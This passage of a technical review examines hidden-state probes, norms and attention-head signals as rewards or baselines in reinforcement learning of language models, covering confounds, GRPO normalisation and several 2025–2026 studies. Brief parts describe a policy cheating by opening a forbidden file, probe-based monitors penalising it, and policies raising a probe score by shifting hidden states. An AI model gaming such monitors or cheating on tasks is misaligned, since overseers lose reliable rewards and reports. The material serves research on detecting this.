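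Di Cicco then removed the effect of length from the hidden states, a step called residualisation. For each of the 2,560 entries, this means fitting a straight line on the training tasks to predict the entry from the number of prompt tokens, then keeping only the difference between the actual and predicted values. If the line for one entry is 2 + 0.01 × tokens, it predicts 5 for a 300-token prompt, so an entry of 5.8 leaves 0.8. A probe fitted to these remainders still had an AUROC of 0.842. More flexible models of prompt length did no better than the simple one, so length explains little of the result. But prompt length is only a rough sign of difficulty. The 444 programming tasks came in easy, medium and hard tiers, and a baseline that used the tier would have been a tougher test.

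Answer length can explain a within-question result, but prompt length cannot, because all attempts at one task share the same prompt. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) controls for answer length when testing a probe that detects answers with claims their source documents do not support. Length alone detected these answers with an AUROC of 0.664. Comparing answers only within the same tenth of the length range lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881, so most of its ranking ability did not come from length.

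A token limit can make correctness labels depend on solution length. In a GSM8K test by Kirin, 60.6% of answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers that gave a readable result were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong under the shorter limit were probably unfinished, and a probe trained on such labels may learn to recognise long solutions.

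Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used a stronger baseline than length for hard mathematics problems. Their text classifier used eleven features, including the number and length of sentences, the position of the final answer and how often the model checked or revised its work. It had an AUROC of 0.78 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Qwen3-8B. A small transformer used as a probe on the hidden states reached 0.81 for both. The researchers had decided in advance to count only a lead of at least 0.05, which the probe did not reach. Adding its score to the eleven features still improved the prediction, so the hidden states provided some information beyond those features.

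Probes had more trouble beating length when the task was to find the step where a solution went wrong, which matters for any reward that scores individual steps. Subhnil and colleagues sampled continuations from successive points in each wrong solution to find the step after which no more than 10% of continuations succeeded from any later point. No single probe located this step more accurately than a rule that used only the solution's length and always picked a late step. For Qwen3-4B, a probe trained for this task did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. The probe for overall correctness gave a final score of at least 0.5 to 81% of Qwen3-8B's wrong solutions that a single step had made unrecoverable, so as a reward it would treat most of them as probably right.

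### Difficulty and other shortcuts in the question

A probe can also learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well this alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly. They encoded the questions with a sentence encoder of 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many of the answers, and trained a classifier on the resulting vectors to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would be correct. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets, although it had no access to LLaMA-3-8B's hidden states or answers.

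The datasets themselves explain part of this. Guessing gets about half of all two-choice questions right but almost no open ones, and a model may be strong in science and weak in history. Seo and colleagues therefore removed the two-choice questions from one dataset, HotpotQA. In another, ParaRel, they put different subjects in the training and test sets. These are the AUROC values before and after:

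| Dataset | Small encoder | Probe on LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, original | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| HotpotQA, no two-choice questions | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| ParaRel, original | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, new subjects in the test | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The probe's lead on ParaRel rose from 0.06 to 0.13, and the researchers conclude that probes rely more on information about the model once the shortcuts are removed. The increase may be partly a ceiling effect, because an AUROC cannot exceed 1 and a strong encoder leaves less room for a lead. The lead was 35% of the gap between the encoder's AUROC and 1 before the change, and 30% after. A safer conclusion is that the probe uses some information beyond subject and question type, and that its original scores overstate how much.

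Kirin found a similar drop on the logic puzzles. Hidden states raised the pooled AUROC by 0.153 over a baseline of token confidence alone, but by only 0.053 (interval −0.006 to 0.109) when the baseline also included facts about the question, such as prompt length and proof depth. On the same puzzles, the probe ranked 74% of held-out pairs correctly. A probe can thus add little across questions and still distinguish answers to the same question, so neither test can replace the other.

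In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the baseline included each question's category, which was a good guide to difficulty because accuracy in the three categories was 62%, 33% and 20%. Hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise. The paper plausibly suggests that this is because correctness depends partly on the world outside the model, which nothing forces the hidden states to represent. By contrast, they must encode whether the model will refuse a question, because the model itself determines that.

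### Added value over the output

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to a detector that already uses information available without them. They trained a separate classifier on each of five blocks of information: the answer given, its surface form, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. Another classifier combined the five scores. They then added a sixth score, from a linear probe on the hidden states, and measured the change in AUROC.

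| Task and model | Five output blocks | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open-ended, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

On the open-ended task, the hidden states add almost nothing, although they reach an AUROC of 0.915 or 0.944 on their own. The model had to name the catalogue code of a cyberattack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a code that does not exist. For Qwen, a classifier that saw only the codes already reached 0.983, perhaps because the same codes could appear in both the training and the test data. When the researchers turned each code into a separate statement for Qwen to read, the gain from the hidden states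 rose to 0.004.

Each gain in the table closes between 14% and 17% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The hidden states therefore seem to help to a similar degree on both tasks, but the open-ended baseline is already much closer to a perfect score.

A weak baseline makes a probe look more valuable. When Li and colleagues removed the generation signals from both detectors, the gain from hidden states grew, but the combined detector got worse. For Llama on multiple choice, the gain was 0.060 when the baseline used only the text of the chosen option and 0.039 when it also used Llama's full explanation. The detectors scored only one answer per multiple-choice question, so these gains come from comparing different questions and may not carry over to a reward.

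Sometimes a single output signal works as well as a probe. Seo and colleagues told LLaMA-3-8B to answer in one word and computed its confidence from the most likely first tokens. On ParaRel with new subjects, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.70 for the probe. On a dataset of longer explanations, it did worse than the probe, with 0.62 against 0.69. The method needs hardly any training, so it is worth trying before a probe.

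### Transfer to new tasks and languages

A reward has to work on all the prompts used to train the language model, which will often differ from those used to train the probe. Rathmayr and colleagues fitted probes on four reader models with one dataset and tested them on another, HaluEval, without refitting. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The probes' training data contained no dialogue, which may explain the lower AUROC there. It did contain summaries, so training a probe on one type of task does not ensure that it will work well on new data of the same type.

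Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, suggest a geometric reason. They averaged the difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answer options over 50 questions, separately for science questions, a biology exam and TruthfulQA. In two of three small models, the directions were nearly perpendicular, with absolute cosines below 0.15. If correctness has a different direction in each task, a linear probe fitted on one task will barely detect it in another. Consistent with this, the direction from the science questions worked on related exam subjects but not on TruthfulQA.

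Evidence on transfer between languages is mixed. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) trained detectors on English answers to TruthfulQA and tested them on Arabic answers to the same questions, and vice versa. Performance fell for all six models, by widely varying amounts. The detectors combine changes in hidden states between layers with attention and token probabilities, so the result is not about hidden states alone. The paper also rescaled each language's features separately, so a detector needs a batch of answers in the new language before it can score any of them.

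*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) reports much better transfer from Hindi or English to Hinglish, which mixes the two languages within a sentence. The AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.99 for three models. Mistral-7B's result is less convincing because fewer than 1% of its 2,242 Hinglish answers, at most 22, counted as faithful. The labels are also doubtful because they came from word overlap with a reference answer. Singh made the Hinglish data by replacing Hindi words in the passages and questions with English ones. If the reference answers stayed in Hindi, a correct answer that used the English word could count as a hallucination, and the probe might partly be detecting the language of the answer.

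### Reading another model's text

Most probes use the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. If another model's hidden states work as well, the signal is in the text and does not depend on information available only inside the model that wrote it. Rathmayr and colleagues tested probes on four observer models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, that were given answers by six other models together with the question and source documents. The AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894. Leaving one of the six models out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02, so the probe also works on answers from a model it was not trained on. The researchers did not train a probe on the six models' own hidden states, so it is unclear how much better that would have worked.

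Their results also show that pooling answers from different writers can inflate the AUROC. Only 9.3% of GPT-4's answers contained an unsupported claim, against 55.8% of Mistral-7B's, so a probe can get a high pooled AUROC by detecting who wrote each answer. For the largest observer, the AUROC was 0.894 with all answers pooled but averaged 0.857 within each writer's answers. The dataset has one answer from each of six writers for every prompt, so it could support a within-question test, but that test would have to control for the writer.

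When the researchers accidentally loaded an observer at a different numerical precision from the one used for fitting, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. A training system that compresses the reader model to save memory could have the same problem.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models have private knowledge of their own correctness. They fitted probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's, with both models reading only the question. On the full test sets, the other model's hidden states worked about as well as the model's own for two of three models on factual questions and for all three in mathematics.

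This is not conclusive, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe on one model could therefore detect that model's own chance of success and use it to predict the other's. To rule this out, Ashuach and colleagues also tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states then had an advantage on factual questions, averaging 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC across layers in an extended comparison, but still had none in mathematics.

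The selection probably exaggerates even this small advantage. On these questions, any information in the other model's hidden states about its own success pushes its probe toward the wrong prediction. Some private information must exist for the effect to appear, but it seems limited to recalling facts. These probes also read only the question, so they cannot rank two answers to it.

### Whether hidden states hold more than the output

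Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, argued early on that hidden states hold more information than the output. They fitted a linear classifier to the hidden states at the exact answer tokens and found that it detected errors better than existing methods. In the strongest form of this idea, a model's hidden states would rank the right answer above wrong ones even though the model almost never writes it. A reward based on those states could then teach the model to use knowledge it already has. But the classifiers transferred poorly between different skills, which Orgad and colleagues took as evidence against a universal signal of truth.

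Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as output. Hidden states clearly hold more information than the verdict a model gives when asked directly. Rathmayr and colleagues asked each observer model whether any part of an answer lacked support, and scored the answer by the probability of "Yes". The AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728. They used one untuned prompt, and the probes had learned from 15,090 labelled answers, but the probes scored at least 0.166 higher for every observer. When the baseline combines text, probabilities and repeated samples, the advantage of hidden states shrinks to the small gains that Li and colleagues measured. It can disappear when the baseline is a model trained on the text. On the held-out logic pairs, a language model that Kirin had fine-tuned on the visible text ranked 72% correctly, against the probe's 74%.

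Armstrong and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.693 for judging question-and-answer pairs, compared with 0.578 for the model's log-probability, which is a weak baseline. More relevant here, scoring the options for each science question along the correctness direction raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 44.4% to 66.5%. These options came from the test, so they may differ in ways that the model's own answers do not. The paper has also appeared under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that Armstrong and colleagues no longer support the stronger claim.

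Other researchers question what the probes detect. Servedio et al. (2025) argue that earlier studies often relied on unrealistic synthetic data, so their results may not hold for text that models write. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. When a false answer draws on knowledge the model has, the hidden states largely overlap with those for true answers, and standard detectors fail. A reward based on such a signal would give higher scores to answers the model recalls readily, including common misconceptions.

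Overall, the evidence for large amounts of hidden knowledge is weak. A well-trained reader of the text could often make the same judgement as a probe, but the probe can still be worth having because it takes much less compute to run. Whether the model itself uses the direction that a probe reads is a separate question, which researchers test by changing the hidden states.

Most of these checks can run before any training, on one set of labelled answers with several per question.

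| Check | How to run it | What failing it means |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | Compare right and wrong answers to each question | The score ranks questions and cannot guide GRPO or best-of-N |
| Length | Score answers by length alone, then compare answers of similar length | A token count would work as well, and training may mostly change length |
| Difficulty | Add the question's type, subject and difficulty to the baseline, or use a small encoder | The pooled AUROC mostly describes the mix of questions |
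| Output signals | Fit a detector on text, probabilities and agreement, with and without hidden states | Hidden states add nothing that cheaper signals lack |
| Transfer | Apply the probe to new tasks or languages without refitting | Each new kind of training prompt needs new labels |
| Another reader | Fit the same probe to a different model that reads the answers | If the other model does as well, the signal is in the text, and a separate frozen reader can supply the score |

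## Connecting a hidden-state score to reinforcement learning

Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. If the policy is also the reader model, the score changes along with the answers. Anyone who uses a hidden-state score in training therefore has to decide which model's hidden states to read and what role the score plays in the update.

### Two routes to a higher score

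Suppose the policy reads its own answers. Let π(y) be the probability that it writes answer y, and s(y) the score that its hidden states give that answer. The average score is

J = Σ π(y) s(y),

summed over all possible answers. Both factors depend on the policy's weights, so by the product rule the gradient has two parts:

∇J = Σ s(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇s(y).

The first sum changes which answers the policy writes, while the second changes an answer's score without changing its text. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split for a penalty on unwanted behaviour.

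Standard policy-gradient code treats each reward as a fixed number, so it computes only the first sum and does not differentiate through the score. If it included the second sum, training on a norm would directly lengthen the hidden states, and training on a linear probe would push them in the direction of the probe's weights.

Leaving out the second sum does not keep the hidden states still, as Fel and colleagues point out. The policy uses the same weights to write an answer and to compute its hidden states, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the hidden states of others. The rise in the average score over one update is exactly

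(old scores of the new answers − old scores of the old answers) + (new scores of the new answers − old scores of the new answers),

where each term is an average. Suppose a policy writes answer A, with a norm of 10, half the time and answer B, with a norm of 9, the other half. The average is 9.5. After an update it writes A 60% of the time, which would raise the average to 9.6 if the norms had stayed the same. But the new weights give A a norm of 10.4 and B a norm of 9.5, so the average is 10.04. Of the total rise of 0.54, only 0.10 comes from the change in text.

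Part of this drift does not affect GRPO. If every answer's score rises by the same amount, the group mean rises by that amount too, and the advantages stay the same. The drift does harm when it changes how the answers rank, or when the score has to pass a fixed threshold.

Norms measured before the final normalisation are especially prone to drift, because the output doesn't depend on them. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes the scale of the final representation as drifting during training because nothing in the objective corrects it. A KL penalty would not prevent this drift, because it compares output probabilities, which stay the same when the whole vector is scaled up. Probe scores can drift as well. In one run in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the hidden states drifted steadily under a probe penalty, even though the behaviour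 the penalty was meant to prevent never appeared.

### Choosing the reader model

The live policy is the cheapest reader, but it leaves both routes open.

If a frozen copy of the starting policy computes the score, the same text always gets the same score, so the policy being trained cannot raise its score just by changing its hidden states. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that training with a KL penalty already keeps such a copy in memory. The penalty also requires running the copy on every rollout, so getting its hidden states takes little extra computation.

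The policy can raise its score by changing what it writes, whichever model processes the text. If the frozen copy produces hidden states with larger norms for connectives such as "if" and "but", the policy can learn to write more of them. The frozen copy also has to score text that is less and less like the starting policy's, and a probe fitted to the old answers may become less accurate on the new ones.

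A compromise is to replace the frozen copy with the current policy at intervals. Between replacements, changes in the policy's hidden states cannot directly affect the reward, but each replacement brings the accumulated drift into it. In the example above, the whole 0.44 would enter the reward at once. A probe may also need refitting to the new copy, with fresh labels.

The closest evidence on how often to refresh the copied reader comes from image classifiers. Fel and colleagues trained a network to tell land birds from water birds, and penalised it for relying on the background along one direction in its hidden states. When that direction stayed fixed, the information about the background moved to a different one. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps kept up with this movement, and accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from about 85% to 95%. The gradient passed through the penalty,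 so the hidden states were under more pressure to move than in ordinary policy-gradient training. Fel and colleagues also recomputed the direction on the live network instead of using a copied reader, so the 50-step interval is not a guide for language models.

The last option is to have a different model read the answers. In one experiment, Fel and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B to read answers by Qwen3.5-9B. Like a frozen copy, a separate reader prevents the policy from raising its score by changing its own hidden states, and it can be stronger than the policy. It needs its own probe and an extra pass over every answer. It also cannot use information that is only in the policy's hidden states, though the earlier tests with other reader models suggest that this loss is often small.

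### How small differences become strong signals

GRPO discards the size of the differences within a group, whichever model supplies the score. For example, four answers with average norms of 10.0, 10.2, 9.9 and 10.1 have a mean of 10.05 and a standard deviation of 0.112, so their advantages are about −0.45, 1.34, −1.34 and 0.45.

A toy policy illustrates their effect. It can write only these four answers and starts with a probability of 25% for each. Each update uses every answer once and adds a tenth of each answer's advantage to that answer's logit.

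| Average norm | Advantage | Probability after 1 update | After 20 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | −0.45 | 23.8% | 2% |
| 10.2 | 1.34 | 28.4% | 83% |
| 9.9 | −1.34 | 21.8% | 0.4% |
| 10.1 | 0.45 | 26.0% | 14% |

After 20 updates, the policy writes the second answer 83% of the time, but the average norm has risen only 1.3%. The norms differ by at most 3%, but they push the policy towards the second answer more strongly than a verifier would. A verifier gives advantages of +1 and −1 when two answers are right and two are wrong.

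One remedy is to omit the division, which would shrink the advantages to −0.05, 0.15, −0.15 and 0.05. Another is to divide by a fixed number, such as the typical standard deviation over many questions. With either remedy, a group whose norms barely differ produces a weak update.

### Five roles for the score

A score can be the whole reward, or it can modify a verifier's verdict. Let v be the verdict, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and let s be a score between 0 and 1. The table shows the advantages of four answers under each design. The first four rows use GRPO's formula, and the last subtracts a baseline b of 0.4 from the reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

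| Role | Formula | A: right, s = 0.6 | B: right, s = 0.4 | C: wrong, s = 0.9 | D: wrong, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole reward | r = s | 0.29 | −0.48 | 1.45 | −1.26 |
| Added term | r = v + 0.5s | 1.07 | 0.87 | −0.62 | −1.31 |
| Product | r = v × s | 1.35 | 0.58 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| Filter | r = v, if s ≥ 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 | dropped |
| Baseline | advantage = v − b | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

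When the score is the **sole reward**, it can push the policy towards any text that raises the score. Here C, a wrong answer, gets the strongest push. This design is the only one of the five that works without a verifier or other reward.

An **added term** has the form r = v + λs. If s stays between 0 and 1 and λ is below 1, a wrong answer can never get a higher reward than a right one. A norm has no upper limit, so no fixed λ gives this guarantee. A small λ doesn't always limit the score's effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When all four answers are wrong, the rewards are just λs, so λ cancels and the advantages are the same as with the score as sole reward, even if λ is 0.001.

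Fel and colleagues use a version that avoids this. Their policy had to reach a target number by combining given numbers, and could cheat by opening a forbidden file. A probe scored each rollout for signs of cheating. They standardised these scores within each group of 32 rollouts to get z, and changed the reward to

r′ = r − λ_g z, where λ_g = 0.4 × min(1, σ_g / σ_ref).

Here σ_g is the standard deviation of the task rewards in the group, and σ_ref is its value at the start of training. If all 32 rollouts earn the same task reward, λ_g is zero and the probe has no influence. This prevents the probe from ranking the rollouts in such a group, but it also removes the penalty for cheating if every rollout cheats and earns the full task reward.

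With a **product**, r = v × s, wrong answers get zero reward however high their score. The reward for right answers still depends on the score, so the policy can drift towards whatever style of correct answer scores highest. The score must not be negative, because a right answer with a negative score would rank below every wrong one. A linear probe's raw output is often negative, but using the probe's probability as the score avoids this problem.

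A **filter** removes rollouts before GRPO computes the advantages. It can never give a wrong answer a positive advantage, because the verifier still grades the rollouts that remain. But it also never pushes the policy away from the rollouts it removes, so D in the table gets no penalty even though it is wrong. This may be why cheating stopped in only one of three runs when Fel and colleagues removed the cheating rollouts instead of penalising them. A filter can also remove right answers with low scores, which then go unrewarded. With a live reader, a fixed threshold on a norm may end up keeping every rollout or none as the hidden states drift.

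As a **baseline**, the score only estimates how well the policy should do on the question, and the verifier alone determines the reward for each answer. A baseline therefore cannot train the policy to raise the score, as long as it does not depend on the sampled answer.

### The condition for a harmless baseline

A baseline reduces noise. If a policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time, a baseline of 0.9 gives right answers an advantage of 0.1 and wrong ones −0.9. Without the baseline, every right answer has a weight of 1, so the update depends heavily on which answers the policy happened to sample.

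Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, set out when this leaves the average update unchanged. The baseline's contribution to the gradient, averaged over answers, is

Σ π(y) b ∇log π(y) = b ∇Σ π(y) = b ∇1 = 0.

The first step moves b outside the sum, which is valid only if b does not depend on y. A score read at the end of the question meets this condition because it is the same for every answer to that question, which is also why it cannot rank those answers.

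A score computed from the answer itself breaks the condition. Suppose two correct answers each earn a reward of 1, but their predicted rewards are 0.9 and 0.3. Subtracting the predictions gives advantages of 0.1 and 0.7, so the score acts as a penalty and the policy learns to write correct answers that the probe scores low.

Choi and colleagues tested this in training. Their method, POISE, fits a linear probe to the current policy's hidden states and token entropies to predict the reward. With one rollout per question, Qwen3-4B averaged 47.5% on seven mathematics benchmarks when the baseline used only the question, and 40.7% when it also used the answer. The full method reached 50.1% by sampling two independent answers per question, which lets it compute each answer's baseline from the other.

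Choi and colleagues compared POISE with two methods that use no hidden states, RLOO and DAPO, on a broader set of 17 benchmarks. RLOO uses the other answer's reward as the baseline. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, used eight answers per question.

| Model | RLOO, 2 answers | DAPO, 8 answers | POISE, 2 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.4 | 56.8 | 58.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 49.9 |

RLOO is the closest comparison because it differs from POISE mainly in the baseline, and POISE beats it by 1.6 to 1.7 points. The policy that the probe reads changes during training, but this does little harm because the researchers refit the probe at every step with new verifier rewards. The probe's accuracy stayed stable throughout.

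### Where the value information sits

The expected final reward from a given point in an answer is called its value. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small two-layer network to predict value from the hidden states of one layer. To test how much of the hidden state the network needed, they removed the entries with the smallest weights. The AUROC stayed roughly constant even when fewer than 1% of the entries remained. They call these remaining entries value neurons.

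At the end of the question, before any answer was generated, the value neurons predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks. A linear probe on the full hidden state reached 0.60, and question length alone reached 0.62. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. The 0.67 figure uses the best pruning level, which favours the method.

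Zeroing the top 1% of value neurons in a single early layer lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four choices of layer. Zeroing random entries left accuracy at 74.6%. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the selected entries may overlap with the unusually large ones described earlier. Zeroing those large entries could damage the model whether or not they encode value.

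They also found a sparse set of entries that predicts how much each paragraph changes the value. Using these entries to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each step raised average accuracy on MATH-500 across three models to 72.3%, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative. This result comes from search, not training, but it suggests that a very small probe may be enough for a baseline.

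### A separate baseline for each part of an answer

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, even if a single step decided the outcome. Value estimates at each point in the answer would let training assign different advantages to different steps. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to compute these estimates from rollouts that training has already produced.

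For each partial answer, Hista finds the partial answers to the same question with the most similar hidden states and averages their final rewards, weighting each by 1/distance. If three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 have final rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the estimate is (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.86, compared with a plain average of 0.67. Hista uses the last layer by default, but its error barely changed with other layers, so it probably matters little whether the final normalisation has been applied. Numca groups partial answers by the numbers that have appeared in the text so far, without using hidden states.

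To measure accuracy, Chen and colleagues generated 20 new continuations from each partial answer and used their average reward as the reference. The table gives the average absolute error for answers by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The critic is a separate value model, like the one that the older algorithm PPO trains.

| Estimate | Number-heavy maths | Other maths | Science | General | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
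| Group mean | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Numca | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| Two new continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |

Hista was about as accurate as running two new continuations from every point, which would take far more compute. But on number-heavy problems, matching the numbers in the text worked better than comparing hidden states. Some of the error in every row comes from the reference, an average of 20 continuations, which has a standard error of 0.11 when the true chance of success is 50%.

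The paper's proof that Hista improves on the group mean adds little to these measurements, because it assumes that the weights shift the estimate in the right direction and by no more than twice the original bias. This is equivalent to assuming that the new bias is no larger than the old one.

Hista also doesn't fully meet the condition for a harmless baseline, because the neighbours of a partial answer can include other points in the same answer, which share its final reward. If an answer is unlike all the others, its own reward dominates the estimate, and its later tokens get an advantage near zero. Chen and colleagues describe this effect as a concentration on key steps, and suggest it as one reason Hista sometimes does worse than the group mean.

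In training, Hista improved the average benchmark score in 19 of 21 comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.3 points, and added less than a second to each update. In the other two, the score fell by 0.2 and 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger drop partly to the randomness of reinforcement learning, which could equally explain the smallest gains.

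## Training runs rewarded by norms, gradients and similarity

In a baseline run, the reward comes only from the verifier. Five projects train language models to raise or lower a geometric quantity: the norms of attention outputs, the size or direction of a gradient, the similarity between hidden states, or the distance they move between layers. Three of the projects also check answers against a reference, and all three report gains. The other two do not check answers this way; one reports large gains, and in the other accuracy collapsed. None of the five uses the plain norm of the final-layer hidden state as its reward.

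### Attention-head norms as a risk score

In a retrieval system, a model answers from passages that the system looks up, but it may add claims that the passages don't support. In *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026) train a system to avoid such claims by measuring its attention heads. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head produces its own vector at every token.

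The idea comes from NoVo, a 2025 method by Ho and colleagues. According to Jia and colleagues, the norms of certain heads differ between true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and NoVo picks an answer by majority vote over these norms. Like the norm-based selection described earlier, NoVo does not train the model.

To find useful heads, the researchers take a true and a false answer to the same TruthfulQA question, average each head's norm over the tokens of each answer, and compare the two averages. They use these labelled answers to learn, for each head, whether a larger norm indicates a true or a false answer. A head with the larger norm on the true answer in 70 of 100 pairs is therefore as accurate as one with the larger norm on the false answer in 70 of 100. The researchers keep roughly the most accurate tenth of the heads in a window of middle layers.

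A small neural network, the critic, turns the norms of the selected heads into a risk score H between 0 and 1. Its inputs are the mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation of each head's norm over the answer's tokens. The researchers train it on the TruthfulQA pairs and then freeze it. The best version had an AUROC of 0.76 on held-out pairs.

TruthfulQA tests whether an answer is true, not whether a given passage supports it. A second critic, trained on labels for unsupported claims, reached an AUROC of 0.74, so head norms contain some information about support. But the reward uses the TruthfulQA critic, and the paper gives no AUROC for that critic on unsupported claims. In one worrying published example, the question was why a Russian grand duke's wife died, and the selected passages did not state the cause. The model answered "not mentioned", and the critic gave this a high risk score.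 The answer was faithful to the passages, but wrong by the benchmark, which listed "stroke" as the correct answer.

The full reward is

R = αF1 − λH, with α = 1 and λ = 0.08.

F1 measures word overlap with a reference answer, so it acts as a soft verifier. Extra words lower it whether or not they are supported. The penalty never exceeds 0.08, so an answer with an F1 0.1 higher always earns more. This reward trains three adapters, which are small sets of weights added to one frozen model. One rewrites the question, one selects passages and one writes the answer. The advantage is the reward minus a running average of recent rewards, usually normalised over the batch. Because a batch mixes answers with very different F1 values, normalisation does not magnify small differences in H as it would in a GRPO group of equally good answers.

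The main comparison is with MMOA-RAG, an earlier system with a similar structure and a reward based on F1. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer contained an unsupported claim:

| Model | MMOA-RAG | With the head-norm penalty | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 21.2% | 10.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 30.3% | 24.7% | 5.6 |
| Llama2-13B | 31.0% | 27.7% | 3.3 |

With Qwen2.5-7B as a second judge, the new system's rates were 21.1% and 24.1% on the first and last of these models. The paper doesn't report this judge's rates for MMOA-RAG, so these results confirm the level of the new system's rates but can't confirm the drop from MMOA-RAG.

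These drops also don't isolate the effect of the head norms, because the two systems differ in other ways. Isolating it would require a comparison with the same system trained without H, but the researchers report only that version's overlap with the reference answers. Removing the critic lowered Qwen3-8B's average F1 over three datasets from 49.0 to 46.4. Keeping the critic but freezing the answer-writing adapter before reinforcement learning lowered it to 44.8.

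### Shuffled scores and random rewards

Jia and colleagues ran one control that the other four projects lack. They computed H as usual but shuffled the scores among the answers in each batch before subtracting the penalty. The penalties kept the same distribution but no longer had anything to do with the answers that received them. These are the results for RAGTruth, a dataset built to study unsupported claims:

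| Reward | Recall | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 only | 43.8 | 36.0 | 44.4 |
| F1 and shuffled H, λ = 0.08 | 38.2 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| F1 and real H, λ = 0.04 | 48.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| F1 and real H, λ = 0.08 | 48.1 | 38.2 | 47.9 |

About half of the gain in F1 and two thirds of the gain in exact match also appeared when the scores were shuffled, which made the penalties meaningless. The paper gives no error bars for these runs, so the 1.7-point difference in F1 between real and shuffled scores is weak evidence that the critic helps. Recall is stronger evidence, because shuffled scores lowered it by 5.6 points while real scores raised it by 4.3.

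A control of this kind matters because training can improve a model even when the reward contains no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that random rewards substantially improved the mathematics scores of some Qwen models but generally did not help models from other families. A random reward does not depend on the answer, so, like a baseline, it should add nothing to the policy gradient on average. But clipping treats likely and unlikely answers differently, which can strengthen patterns already common in the model's answers. Accuracy rises if one of those patterns is a useful way of solving problems or a format that the grader can read.

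Comparing a model trained on the proposed reward with one trained on a random reward is more informative than comparing it with the untrained model. All five projects train Qwen models, and four train only Qwen models.

### Whether the head norms can move

Jia and colleagues say that freezing the underlying model and the critic keeps the head norms stable during training. But the frozen model writes its answers with an adapter that changes the attention weights. The researchers collect the head norms in a separate scoring pass over the finished answer. They don't say whether the adapter is on during that pass, but they describe the signal as coming from the policy's own representations, which suggests that the adapter is on.

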